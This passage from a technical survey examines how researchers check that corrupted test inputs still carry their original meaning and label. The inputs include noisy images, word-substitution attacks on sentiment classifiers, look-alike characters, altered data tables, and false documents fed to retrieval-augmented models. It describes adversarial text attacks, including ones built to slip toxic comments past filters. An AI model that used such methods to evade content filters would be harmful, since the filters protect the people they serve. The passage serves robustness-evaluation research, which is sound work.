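Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence of validity than it appears. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), the scores of two vision-language filters correlated at 0.88 with each other, but their average correlated at only 0.72 with a trained person's scores. Noise in the one person's scores could explain part of the gap, but the two filters may also make the same mistakes.

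### Auditing accepted and rejected images

People can check a sample of the validator's decisions. If they check only the accepted images, they can see how many invalid ones got through, but they can't detect circularity because the sample leaves out the wrongly rejected images. Duan and colleagues therefore also had their annotators label 200 rejected cases.

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) tests a validator on driving-simulator images restyled as, for example, desert or night scenes. The validator outlines the road before and after the change and accepts the new image if the outlines match closely enough. People compared the original and restyled images in 54 accepted and 54 rejected pairs, and reached a two-thirds majority on 87 of them. They found that the road had changed in 3 of 51 accepted pairs (6%) and had not changed in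 16 of 36 rejected pairs (44%). The paper reports these errors as 3% and 18% because it divides by all 87 pairs, which makes the validator look more accurate than it was.

In this sample, the validator missed 3 of the 23 invalid pairs, or 13%. That figure depends on the sample having equal numbers of accepted and rejected pairs. If the validator accepted 900 of 1,000 images in use, and the same share of each group were invalid as in the sample, about 53 accepted images and 56 rejected ones would be invalid. The validator would then miss nearly half of the invalid images. To correct for this, a tester can weight the two halves of an audit by how often each verdict occurs in use.

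Auditors need a way to say they can't tell. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports the share of images marked "Unsure" separately from the share that kept their label, so ambiguous images stay in the results.

Human labels can also change on a second look. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators reviewed difficult ImageNet images alongside four anonymous sets of labels, one from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy against the annotators' labels rose from about 34% before the review to 55% after it. The paper concludes that even trained annotators' earlier corrections were not entirely reliable, although the suggested labels may also have swayed some annotators.

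An audit sometimes shows that a validator would do more harm than good. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters photographs with language and diffusion models, people correctly classified 99.7% of the altered images in the classification task. If 3 images in 1,000 are invalid and a validator wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, it discards about 50 good images to remove at most 3 bad ones.

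## Do edited texts keep their meaning and their label?

Noise can change every pixel of a photograph so slightly that nobody notices. Text has no equivalent, because the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Changing one character can reverse the answer, as replacing "not" with "now" did in the fever sentence. Changing "prescribed" to "proscribed" has a similar effect, because "proscribed" means forbidden.

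Testers edit text in four main ways. The table applies each to the hotel review "The rooms were dirty and the staff were rude", which has a negative label.

| Kind of edit | Edited review | How the label can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | The rooms were drity and the staff were rude. | The misspelling is unreadable or forms another word. |
| Look-alike characters | The rooms were d1rty and the staff were rude. | Readers can't make out the word. |
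| Word substitution | The rooms were filthy and the staff were rude. | The new word means something else here, as "earthy" would. |
| Paraphrase | The rooms needed cleaning and nobody on the staff was polite. | The new sentence drops or reverses a claim. |

Much of the human evidence concerns word substitution in sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a review is positive or negative. Most programs that make these edits use worst-case search, replacing words until the model changes its answer. Researchers call such a program an attack, and its success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which it finds an edit that changes the model's answer.

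### Why a small distance doesn't protect the meaning

An attack needs an automatic rule for which edits to allow. Counting changed characters is the simplest, but "proscribed" passes any such rule. Most attacks on words therefore compare vectors, the lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to a word or a whole sentence. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

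cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Identical vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0. If u and v both have length 1, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so requiring a high cosine is the same as allowing only a small distance.

A toy example shows why a high cosine for the whole text is weak protection. Suppose a text's vector is the average of its word vectors, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Replacing one of n words with an unrelated word then gives a cosine of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.875 for an eight-word sentence, 0.98 for a 50-word review and 0.996 for a 250-word one. A tester who required a cosine of at least 0.98 would accept the replacement of "terrible" with "wonderful" in the 50-word review.

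Real sentence encoders are better than this because their developers train them to distinguish meanings. But their scores still summarise the whole text, so they may barely change when an edit alters the one word that matters, just as SSIM barely changes when a grey square covers a road sign.

### Setting the limits from human ratings

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sorted the possible requirements for an edited text into four kinds of constraint:

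- **Meaning:** the edited text means the same as the original.
- **Grammar:** the edit introduces no grammatical errors.
- **Overlap:** the two texts share most of their characters, for example because the edit distance between them is small.
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader would not suspect that somebody had altered the text.

Preserving a text's meaning is different from preserving its label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. An edit can also change the meaning but keep the label, as when "terrible" becomes "boring" in a negative film review.

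Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the original and edited texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this question is misleading because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. For example, "The staff were rude" and "The staff were polite" could get a high rating. They instead asked people to rate their agreement that the edits preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed requiring an average of at least 4. The argument is convincing, but they report no ratings of the same pairs using both questions, so the size of the effect is unclear.

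They used their question to test two attacks, GeneticAttack and TextFooler, which replace words with supposed synonyms. For each attack and dataset, ten Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 100 successful edits. GeneticAttack's edits averaged 2.70 and TextFooler's 3.28, so neither attack passed. One TextFooler edit changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling".

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. They asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. For whole sentences, they generated edits at five minimum similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 edits per level. They chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning had survived.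 They also changed the sentence encoder and added a grammar checker, but kept TextFooler's search procedure.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
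| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

They removed the new constraints one at a time to see which mattered most. Without the word limit, attack success rose to between 53 and 87%, depending on the dataset. Without the sentence limit, it was between 23 and 45%. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference, so the word limit accounted for most of the reduction in attack success.

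TextFooler's developers had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler looked stronger because it allowed worse edits. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

Morris and colleagues conclude that the models were relatively robust to synonym substitution once the edits had to preserve meaning and grammar. The fall from 86.6% to 10.6% doesn't measure the share of edits that were invalid, because a strict limit also rejects good edits, and an edit that shifts the meaning may leave the label unchanged. Measuring how often that happens requires asking readers to label the edited texts.

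### Asking readers for the label

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) studied this question with 378 participants. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on three sets of reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. Each participant read five edited and five unedited texts, one at a time, and marked each as positive or negative. Participants did not see the originals of the edited texts.

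People gave the original label to 71.9% of the edited texts and 88.8% of the unedited ones, so ordinary disagreement accounts for 11 of the 28 points by which the edited texts fall short of 100%. The other 17 points could come from edits that reverse the sentiment, edits that make the text so unclear that people guess, or a mixture of the two. If edits either reverse the sentiment or leave it alone, and people read both kinds of text equally well, the share of reversed texts is 0.169 / (0.888 − 0.112), or about 22%. If edits instead make some texts so unclear that people guess, the share of unclear texts is 0.169 / (0.888 − 0.5), or about 44%.

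The attacks differed widely. The table shows four of the nine.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers thought a computer had altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

BAE's edits looked more natural than Kuleshov's but kept the label much less often. BAE uses a language model to propose words that fit the surrounding sentence. "Good" fits most places where "bad" does, which could explain why BAE's edits read well but often change the label. A tester who screened edits only for fluency would prefer BAE to Kuleshov.

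Changing more words had no detectable effect on whether readers gave the original label, but it did make texts less clear and more suspicious. This is further evidence against checking validity by limiting the number of changes. A grammar checker was also a poor substitute for readers. It found errors in only 17.7% of the edited texts, while readers reported new errors in 40.6%.

TextFooler's 85.9% is close to the rate for unedited texts, even though the raters recruited by Morris and colleagues doubted that its edits preserved meaning. If 86% of TextFooler's successful edits on MR kept their label, removing only the others would lower its success rate from 86.6% to about 74%, still far above 10.6%. This calculation is rough because the two studies used different models and texts, but it suggests that a limit strict enough to preserve meaning also discards many edits that would be valid in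 a test of sentiment classification.

### Why other studies got different rates

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found lower rates for sentiment. Its dataset contains 1.5 million successful edits from twelve attacks, some of which alter characters instead of whole words. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 5,581 edited texts for either sentiment or toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5. For positive, negative and toxic texts, the label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3.

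By this measure, the original label still fit 48.3 to 52.4% of the texts in the three sentiment datasets and 80.7 to 81.3% of those in the three abuse datasets. Sentiment may be easier to change because it can depend on one adjective, as when an attack changed "amateurish" acting to "enthusiastic" acting. An abusive comment may contain several insults, and these usually remain insulting when misspelt.

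The comparison between the two tasks is not quite fair, though. The abuse attacks started only from toxic comments, because the goal was to get toxic text past a filter. A worker who rated everything as toxic would therefore have matched every original label in the abuse datasets. The sentiment datasets included both positive and negative texts, so a worker who gave every text the same rating would have got some labels wrong.

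The gap between about 50% in *TCAB* and 72% in Dyrmishi's study is harder to explain, since both concern sentiment. Part of it may come from how each study treated texts that seemed neutral. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 edited reviews keep their sentiment, 44 have no clear sentiment and 6 are reversed. On a five-point scale, careful readers would give the 44 unclear reviews a 3, which *TCAB* counts as a failure, so the rate would be 50%. Readers who had to choose between positive and negative would guess right on about 22 of the 44, which would raise the rate to 72%. The two studies could therefore differ this much even if their edits preserved sentiment equally well.

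*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether people could write better edits than programs do. In the study, 43 Mechanical Turk workers replaced individual words in 170 IMDB reviews. They had to preserve meaning and grammar, and after each round of changes they saw how the classifier's prediction had changed. Their edits changed the predicted label for 48.8% of the reviews.

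A separate group then rated the sentiment of each edited review on a five-point scale, with about 3.6 raters per text. Only 58% of the human edits that changed the classifier's answer kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for a version of GeneticAttack, and 82% each for BAE and SememePSO. The human figure is based on only about 83 reviews, but its Wilson interval of 47 to 68% is below all four programs' rates, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

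Of the human edits that failed to change the classifier's answer, 90% kept the original sentiment, which suggests that the workers were not careless. Successful edits kept it less often because the workers continued editing until the prediction changed, and the easiest way to change a sentiment prediction is to change the sentiment. Programs can look for less obvious weaknesses because they can query the classifier many more times. Among successful edits that kept the sentiment, people needed an average of 10.9 queries, while TextFooler needed 515.

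BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of cases in the study by Mozes and colleagues but only 55.4% in Dyrmishi's. Text length probably matters, since IMDB reviews often run to hundreds of words and the rest of a long review can make up for one misleading word. In one review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", yet the raters still gave the review the most negative score. Mozes and colleagues also left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3, whereas *TCAB* counted a median of 3 as a failure. Neither difference fully explains why *TCAB* found a rate of only 52.4% on reviews from the same IMDB collection. Its wider range of attacks and less attentive raters may also have contributed.

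### When stricter edits pass the human check

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, got much better results. They noticed that TextFooler's rules allowed edits such as "compelling" to "unconvincing", so they wrote stricter rules. A replacement had to come from a synonym dictionary, keep the same part of speech and pass a sentence-similarity check. It could raise the text's perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the wording is to a language model) by at most 25%. Edits could change at most about 10% of a text's words.

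One of their tasks, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For this task, they edited only the passage and left alone any noun, verb or adjective that also appeared in the question. This precaution is sensible because replacing such a word could break the passage's connection to the question, even if the new word were a good synonym.

Twenty-five graduate students in language processing did the original tasks on unedited texts, randomly edited texts and texts edited by worst-case search. Two students answered each version, and no student saw more than one version of the same text.

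| Task | Unedited | Random edits | Worst-case search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (50 reviews) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| BoolQ (100 questions) | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| SST-2 (100 film-review sentences) | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |

Random edits had no clear effect on accuracy, and edits chosen by search lowered it by only 2 to 5.5 points. Ivgi and Berant conclude that their edits preserve labels, and the results broadly support this. But with only 200 answers per version, even the 5.5-point drop on BoolQ could be due to chance.

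Their stricter rules are the most likely reason these results are better than those of the earlier attacks. The readers were also graduate students in the field, who may read more carefully than the paid crowd workers in the earlier studies. Some of the edits found by the search may also have failed to fool the model. The standard classifier was right on 91.9% of SST-2 sentences before the search and 80.5% after it, so the search can have succeeded on only about 12% of the sentences that the model originally got right. If the students saw an edited version of every sentence, whether or not the edit had fooled the model, a 2.6-point drop overall could mean that about a fifth of the successful edits had lost their label.

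Strict rules also make the test easier. The average SST-2 sentence had only about 28 permitted variants, so a model could pass all of them and still fail on ordinary rewordings that the rules exclude. But IMDB reviews have so many replaceable words that even these rules leave about 10⁶⁴ variants.

The next table compares how the studies asked for a label. The rates for attacks include only edits that changed a model's answer, except possibly in Ivgi and Berant's study.

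| Study | How readers gave the label | Edited texts that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Positive or negative, texts of up to 50 words | 71.9% |
| Asthana and colleagues, sentiment | Five-point scale, neutral usually a failure | 48.3–52.4% |
| Asthana and colleagues, abuse | Five-point scale, toxic originals only | 80.7–81.3% |
| Mozes and colleagues, programs | Five-point scale, neutral left out | 82–93% |
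| Mozes and colleagues, human editors | Five-point scale, neutral left out | 58% |
| Ivgi and Berant | The original task | 83.5–96.0% |

### Judging look-alike characters

Word vectors are little help with a string such as "d1rty", because the question is whether people can read it. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) built the LEGIT dataset to train models that predict legibility. They replaced some of the letters in 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters with similar-looking characters from scripts around the world.

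Annotators saw two altered versions of the same word side by side, with the original hidden. They could answer that one version was more legible, that both were equally legible, or that neither was legible. Seth and colleagues chose this format because people tend to compare items more reliably than they rate them one by one. If an annotator preferred one version, the researchers counted it as legible but made no assumption about the other. After each round, they generated pairs that were harder to tell apart, so the dataset would include more borderline cases.

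The 150 annotators had passed a quality check that another 686 people failed. Three annotators judged each test pair. All three agreed on 49.1% and two agreed on another 43.6%. Seth and colleagues dropped the remaining 7.3%, which probably makes the test somewhat easier than a random sample of altered words.

They trained two kinds of model on these answers. TrOCR, which was first trained to read printed and handwritten text, processes the word as an image. ByT5 is a language model that processes the bytes a computer uses to store each character. Both receive the original word as well as the altered one. The best version of TrOCR was trained both to decide whether a string is legible and to choose the more legible of two strings, and it chose correctly in 86% of pairs.

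For the legible-or-not decision, TrOCR reached an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted strings that are legible) with recall (the share of legible strings that the model accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TrOCR had a precision of 0.914 and a recall of 0.895, which give an F1 of 0.905. Together with its overall accuracy of 86.8%, these figures imply that about 70% of the test strings were legible. A program that accepted every string would then have an F1 of about 0.82, so TrOCR's score is less impressive than it sounds. (The paper gives 0.677 for this baseline, which would require only about half of the strings to be legible.) If 70% were legible, TrOCR accepted about a fifth of the illegible strings. On a harder subset, which left out lightly altered words, its F1 fell to 0.73, and it was 76% accurate at choosing between two similarly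 altered strings.

An edited word can also be legible without preserving the text's label. An annotator who sees "ban" will call it legible, even if the original word was "man". Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words because of this problem, but longer words can have it too, as "prescribed" and "proscribed" show. Asking annotators to type the word they read would catch such cases. Conversely, readers may be able to use the rest of a sentence to work out a word they could not read alone.

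### From invented misspellings to real ones

Many programs that alter characters have had no check that the text keeps its meaning. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) says that earlier methods generally assumed it did. The paper's examples of doubtful misspellings include "dumb" changed to "dub", which is a different word.

They also checked whether people write the misspellings these programs produce. For a small set of offensive words, 51.6% of the misspellings from TextBugger, a widely used program, were used by at least 50 commenters on Reddit. For a longer list of words, the figure was 7.1% in a collection of 34 million news comments. For two other programs, it was 3.2% or less in both sources.

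Le and colleagues collected over 600,000 variants of words from text that people had written, matching them by sound and spelling. In their human evaluation, using these variants preserved meaning over 50% better than TextBugger did. A variant that people use is realistic, but it can still be wrong for a particular sentence. Many of the variants were deliberate attempts to get around a filter or make a joke, so they are not a good sample of accidental typos.

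A tester who wants realistic typos therefore needs to check both where the misspellings come from and how readers understand them. Protecting negations such as "not" removes some of the risk of changing the meaning, but a typo can still turn "prescribed" into "proscribed". Having readers answer the test question from the misspelt text alone would reveal this kind of error.

### What still applies to current language models

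The attack success rates in these studies are out of date. Most of the classifiers were based on BERT or its close relatives, and LEGIT's experiments used a version of GPT-3. That version recovered fewer words as the researchers replaced more letters, but this is weak evidence of how a language model from 2026 would do. Some results also depended on the software around the model. For example, BERT's text preparation removed most accents before the text reached the model, so edits that only added accents had almost no effect.

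The human results are more durable because they depend on the texts and the readers. People gave the original label to 55.4% of the BAE texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, so a new model that labels those texts as people do should match the original labels about as often, however capable it is. A much higher score would be suspicious because the model might be ignoring the edits or might have memorized the original reviews during training.

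A new search against a better model could produce a larger share of invalid edits than the older studies found. Suppose an attack on an older model succeeds on 80 of 100 reviews, with 60 edits that keep the sentiment and 20 that reverse it, so a quarter of the successes are invalid. If a newer model errs on only 5 of the valid edits but correctly changes its answer on all 20 reversed reviews, the attack succeeds 25 times, and 80% of those successes are invalid.

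## How are corrupted questions, documents and tool outputs checked for language models?

A language model often has to answer a question using other material, such as retrieved documents, a spreadsheet or the output of a database search. An edit to this material can leave every word readable and still spoil the test. Suppose a model must work out how many days of leave Ana gets. One document says that staff hired before 2020 get 25 days, and another says that Ana joined in 2018. If a tester deletes Ana's start date, nobody can work out the answer. If the tester adds a second policy that gives the same staff 28 days, the documents support two answers. If the tester instead changes 25 to 28 in the only policy, the documents still support one answer, but it is now 28 days.

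Testers therefore have to check, as INFACT does for video, that the question and its material still have one answer that can be worked out, and that this answer is the original one.

### One arithmetic problem, three edits

Take the problem "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 6 × 8 − 30 = 18.

| Edit | New text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
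| Typo | "6 trays with 8 rols each" | 18 |
| Irrelevant clause | "The bakery opened in 1998." | 18 |
| Clause that looks irrelevant | "Five of the rolls were slightly burnt." | 18, or 13 if burnt rolls don't count |

The typo is harmless because it is in a word. A missing digit, as in "sells 3 rolls", would read just as well but change the answer to 45. The burnt rolls are harder to judge. They are still rolls, so the literal answer is 18, but a reader thinking about what the baker can still sell might subtract them and get 13, assuming none were among the 30 sold. The tester could restore a single answer by asking "How many rolls are left, burnt or not?"

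Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) built the GSM-NoOp benchmark, described in *GSM-Symbolic*, by taking school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and adding statements that seem relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The intended answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as evidence that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

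Critics dispute that the added clauses are irrelevant. People usually assume that a speaker mentions a detail for a reason, and writers of school problems rarely include numbers that pupils don't need. On this view, a model that subtracts the small kiwis has misread what the writer meant, which is a different fault from being unable to reason. The counterargument is that the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, which includes the small ones.

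The defence seems right about the kiwis but weaker for some other problems. One gives the current prices of school supplies and asks what the buyer should pay now, "assuming" that prices were 10% lower last year. Putting the assumption in the question suggests that the reader should use it. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not report how people answered the altered problems. Asking people who had not seen the originals would show which added clauses leave a problem with a single answer. The models tested date from 2024, so the size of the drop is out of date, but the dispute about the wording applies to any model.

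### Auditing each item: TrustDABench

Spreadsheets are harder to check by eye because the evidence may be spread over thousands of rows. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed procedure for tasks in which a model receives a question and data files and writes code to find the answer. They made 2,340 altered tasks. In 1,135, the edit should leave the answer unchanged, for example by reordering the columns or converting kilograms to grams and updating the label. In the other 1,205, the edit deliberately removes or contradicts necessary evidence, so the model should refuse to answer or ask for clarification.

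One language model selects a suitable edit, and a second makes the edit and records what it changed. A program then compares the old and new files to confirm that the edit happened and followed the rules. Finally, a third model acts as judge. For edits that should preserve the answer, it fills in a form whose main checks are these:

| Check | What the judge must establish | Example of a failure |
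|---|---|---|
| Still answerable | All the necessary fields, records and units remain | Splitting a table in two loses some rows |
| One answer preserved | The question still points to one reading of the data | The question asks about "the date", and the edit adds a second date column |
| Answer recomputed | The answers calculated from the old and new files match each other and the answer key | The product code "01" turns into the number 1, so a search misses it |
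| Decoy can be excluded | The question and table show that the added data are not needed | The only reason to prefer the original column is that it comes first |
| Decoy matters | Using the added data would give a different answer | The decoy column has the same values as the original |

The last check is that the decoy gives a different answer from the correct column. Otherwise, the tester couldn't tell whether the model had used the decoy. For renamed columns, Shi and colleagues also test whether the two names are really synonyms. The judge must reject the edit if both names could sensibly appear as separate columns in one table, as "supplier" and "service provider" could.

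The judge recalculates the answer without access to the second model's plan, summary or claimed result. It does have the answer key, which could bias it towards a calculation that reaches the expected number. If it can't verify a requirement, the item fails.

When an edit is meant to make a task unanswerable, the judge must confirm that no reliable way to answer it remains. In one example, the editing model renamed a column of partial scores "Total Score", which was already the name of another column. The question asked for the average performance score, and the two columns gave different results. If the table had also contained all the other partial scores, an analyst could have added them up to identify the true total, and the edit would have failed. GPT-5.5 noticed the duplicate name but chose one of the columns based on a name that the file-reading software had generated.

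Proving that no route to an answer exists is harder than finding one, yet this judge works under looser rules. It can run code at most three times and need not rule out every theoretical alternative. Shi and colleagues write that the judge does not see the selection and construction information, but their published prompt for unanswerable tasks includes the selection plan, the edit summary and the expected reason for refusal. Seeing these makes the judge more likely to repeat the editing model's mistakes. If the judge misses a valid route, a tested model that finds the right answer will lose marks for not refusing.

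Ten experts made the final decision. Each reviewed a share of the items, and an item stayed in the benchmark only if at least 90% of its reviewers voted that it was valid. Items with fewer than ten votes therefore needed unanimous approval. About 86% of the candidates were accepted, leaving 2,340 tasks, so the experts rejected about 380 of roughly 2,700 candidates. If those candidates had already passed the automatic checks, as the procedure implies, relying on model judges alone would have kept many doubtful items in the benchmark.

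The experts also saw the original task, the record of how the models had built the new one, and a model's response. Seeing these helps them find errors in the construction, but it may also make an altered question seem clearer than it is, just as a noisy picture may seem clearer beside its original.

Even a few remaining errors would affect the results. Claude Sonnet 5, the most robust model tested, failed on an average of 9.1% of the edits meant to preserve the answer to questions it had originally answered correctly. If 3% of those edits had changed the answer, about a third of its failures could be errors in the test. Some failures are also due to chance, since a model that gets a question right 95% of the time will fail 5% of repeat attempts without any edit. Rerunning the original questions would measure this.

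### Why an average effect of zero is not enough

Checking every item takes a lot of work, so some testers check whether their edits change accuracy on average. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) adds a sentence before each question to see whether models change their answers. The added sentence should stay on topic without supporting or contradicting any answer. For example, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" precedes a problem about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace.

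To test this neutrality, they used high-school statistics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Each of 26 models answered each question 30 times in its original form and 30 times with added sentences. For each model and question, they calculated

Δ = number correct with added sentences − number correct without them

The values centred on zero for all 26 models, which is good evidence that the sentences did not systematically help or hurt the models on this exam. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every sentence is neutral. They ran the test on only one of their six benchmarks.

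Helpful and harmful sentences can cancel out in the average. Suppose that, in a set of 100 questions, the added sentences give away the answer to ten and raise Δ by 9 on each. On another ten, they contradict the question and lower Δ by 9 on each. The other 80 don't change. The average change in Δ is zero, although a fifth of the questions are flawed.

Individual Δ values help only a little because they vary by chance. If a model is right half the time, the difference in the number of correct answers between two sets of 30 has a standard deviation of √(2 × 30 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.9. A value between −7 and 7 is therefore unremarkable, so a change of over 20 percentage points could go unnoticed. Combining all 26 models' answers to one question would narrow the range to about five percentage points either way, if the answers were independent. Testers could use these combined results to choose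 questions for people to inspect.

Accuracy alone still couldn't show whether those questions were valid. Suppose the added sentence is "Five of the unsold rolls were thrown away", which changes the answer to the baker question from 18 to 13. A model that ignores the sentence will still answer 18, which is correct under the old answer key, so Δ will be zero. Conversely, a harmless sentence may lower accuracy because the model is easily distracted, which is the weakness the test is meant to find.

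### When the evidence is false

The edits so far either preserve the evidence or weaken it. Noise, missing details and filler produce **degraded evidence**, which supports the answer less well. Other tests insert **false evidence**, which supports a different answer, and still count the original answer as correct. Suppose a tester changes the only leave policy from 25 days to 28. The real company may still give 25 days, but a model that reads the document correctly will say 28. A test with false evidence is therefore fair only if the system has some way to find the correct answer.

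To notice an error in a corrupted document, a model needs some evidence of it, such as another document, a contradiction that reveals the error, or something the model learned in training. The same applies to tool outputs. If an inventory database returns 40 instead of 400 and the model has no other source, repeating 40 is reasonable. If the model can also see delivery records that add up to 400, it has a fair chance to notice the mistake.

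In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested corrupted evidence in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a document store and gives the results to a language model along with the question. They turned each question in MMLU's test set into a short reference article that states the correct answer, then had a language model write 12 corrupted versions. Six contained false evidence, either a wrong answer or a contradictory claim, and the other six contained numerical typos or filler.

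Five models each answered 700 of the questions. The table shows their accuracy without documents, with clean documents, and with documents that gave a wrong answer, averaged over three severity levels.

| Model | No documents | Clean documents | Wrong-answer documents | Loss from clean | Loss from no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 25.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 47.2 | 34.5 |
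| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 49.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 70.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 71.4 | 15.1 |

The loss from the no-document score is a fairer measure here than the loss from the clean-document score. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most accuracy relative to its clean-document score, but it could answer only 42.3% of the questions without documents, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses among four options. On most of the others, it had no way to tell that the documents were wrong. Qwen3-32B could answer 83.1% without documents and still fell to 29.9% with false ones, which is much stronger evidence that a model gave up correct knowledge for a false document.

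Most of the degraded documents must still have given away the answer, because Llama 3.1 8B scored between 89.1 and 96.7% with them and about 42% with no documents. Yang and colleagues describe the filler as uninformative and suggest that models discard off-topic content more easily than fluent misinformation, but if Llama had discarded these documents, it should have scored about the same as it did with none. The small losses show that this version of the test was easy, and they are not evidence that the models can cope without relevant documents.

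In another condition, the search covered the whole store, including the true documents. Accuracy ranged from 74.7 to 95.0%, even though about 79% of the retrieved passages came from corrupted documents. Half of the corrupted versions used typos or filler, and these mostly still pointed to the right answer. If the search returned all types of corruption equally often, only about 40% of the passages were false, and a model could often have answered correctly by following the majority.

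A tester's instructions can also prevent a model from using its own knowledge to check a corrupted document. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a small version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from three retrieved passages or reply "Not enough information". When given no passages and allowed to use its own knowledge, the model got 83.7% of answers right. When given true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. It was following its instructions, so it could not have used its own knowledge to check false passages either.

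Fasolino counts the model as "fooled" if it answered correctly with clean passages but not with altered ones, so refusals count too. The fooled rate reached 72.0% when all three passages were altered, but the model declined to answer in 62.9% of those runs. Given what it was allowed to use, refusing may often have been the best response. Only 15.2% of the answers repeated a false detail from the passages.

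### Did the corruption happen, and was the answer right?

Fasolino's paper corrects errors in the automatic test used in an earlier version of the study. The earlier program used a formula that never returned zero to decide how many of the three passages to alter, so even its "clean" baseline contained one altered passage. The new version records which edits took effect. When the program was set to alter numbers in all three passages, it did so only 6% of the time, because most passages had no suitable number. A model that seemed to resist this corruption had therefore often not received it in full.

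The earlier scoring was also faulty because it marked an answer correct if it contained a keyword from the true answer. A model that was asked where the Eiffel Tower is and replied "Madrid, not Paris" would be marked correct. If false passages misled a model on 40 of 100 questions, and in ten of those cases it named the true answer in order to deny it, keyword scoring would give an accuracy of 70% instead of 60%.

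The error in keyword scoring also depends on the type of corruption. Inserting "never" into a sentence leaves the keyword in the passage, where the model can repeat it, while replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" removes it. Keyword scoring can therefore make negation look milder than a swapped name even if both mislead the model equally often. Fasolino's revised program first checks whether the model declined to answer, then scores yes-or-no answers by their meaning, and otherwise accepts a keyword only if it is not negated. This is better, but Fasolino did not compare the new scores with human judgments. The study also covers only 37 distinct questions, and Fasolino could not establish with the new scoring which type of corruption misled the model most.

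### Could the model answer without the corrupted part?

A model may also pass a test because it never needed the corrupted material. Suppose it answers 95 of 100 questions correctly with clean documents, and can answer 80 of those without the documents. If the tester makes the documents useless, the score falls to 80. The model has then failed all 15 questions for which it relied on the documents, even though its overall score looks fairly robust.

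*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) concerns tests in which a model reads a worked solution with some steps altered and then gives an answer. If the model can solve the problem from the question alone, its resistance to the altered steps means little. Garcia calls this the question-solvability confound, and requires testers to measure accuracy from the question alone and show that the full solution raises it significantly. The comparison is fair only if the model is allowed the same amount of working in both conditions, because a model that must answer at once may fail a problem it could solve in writing.

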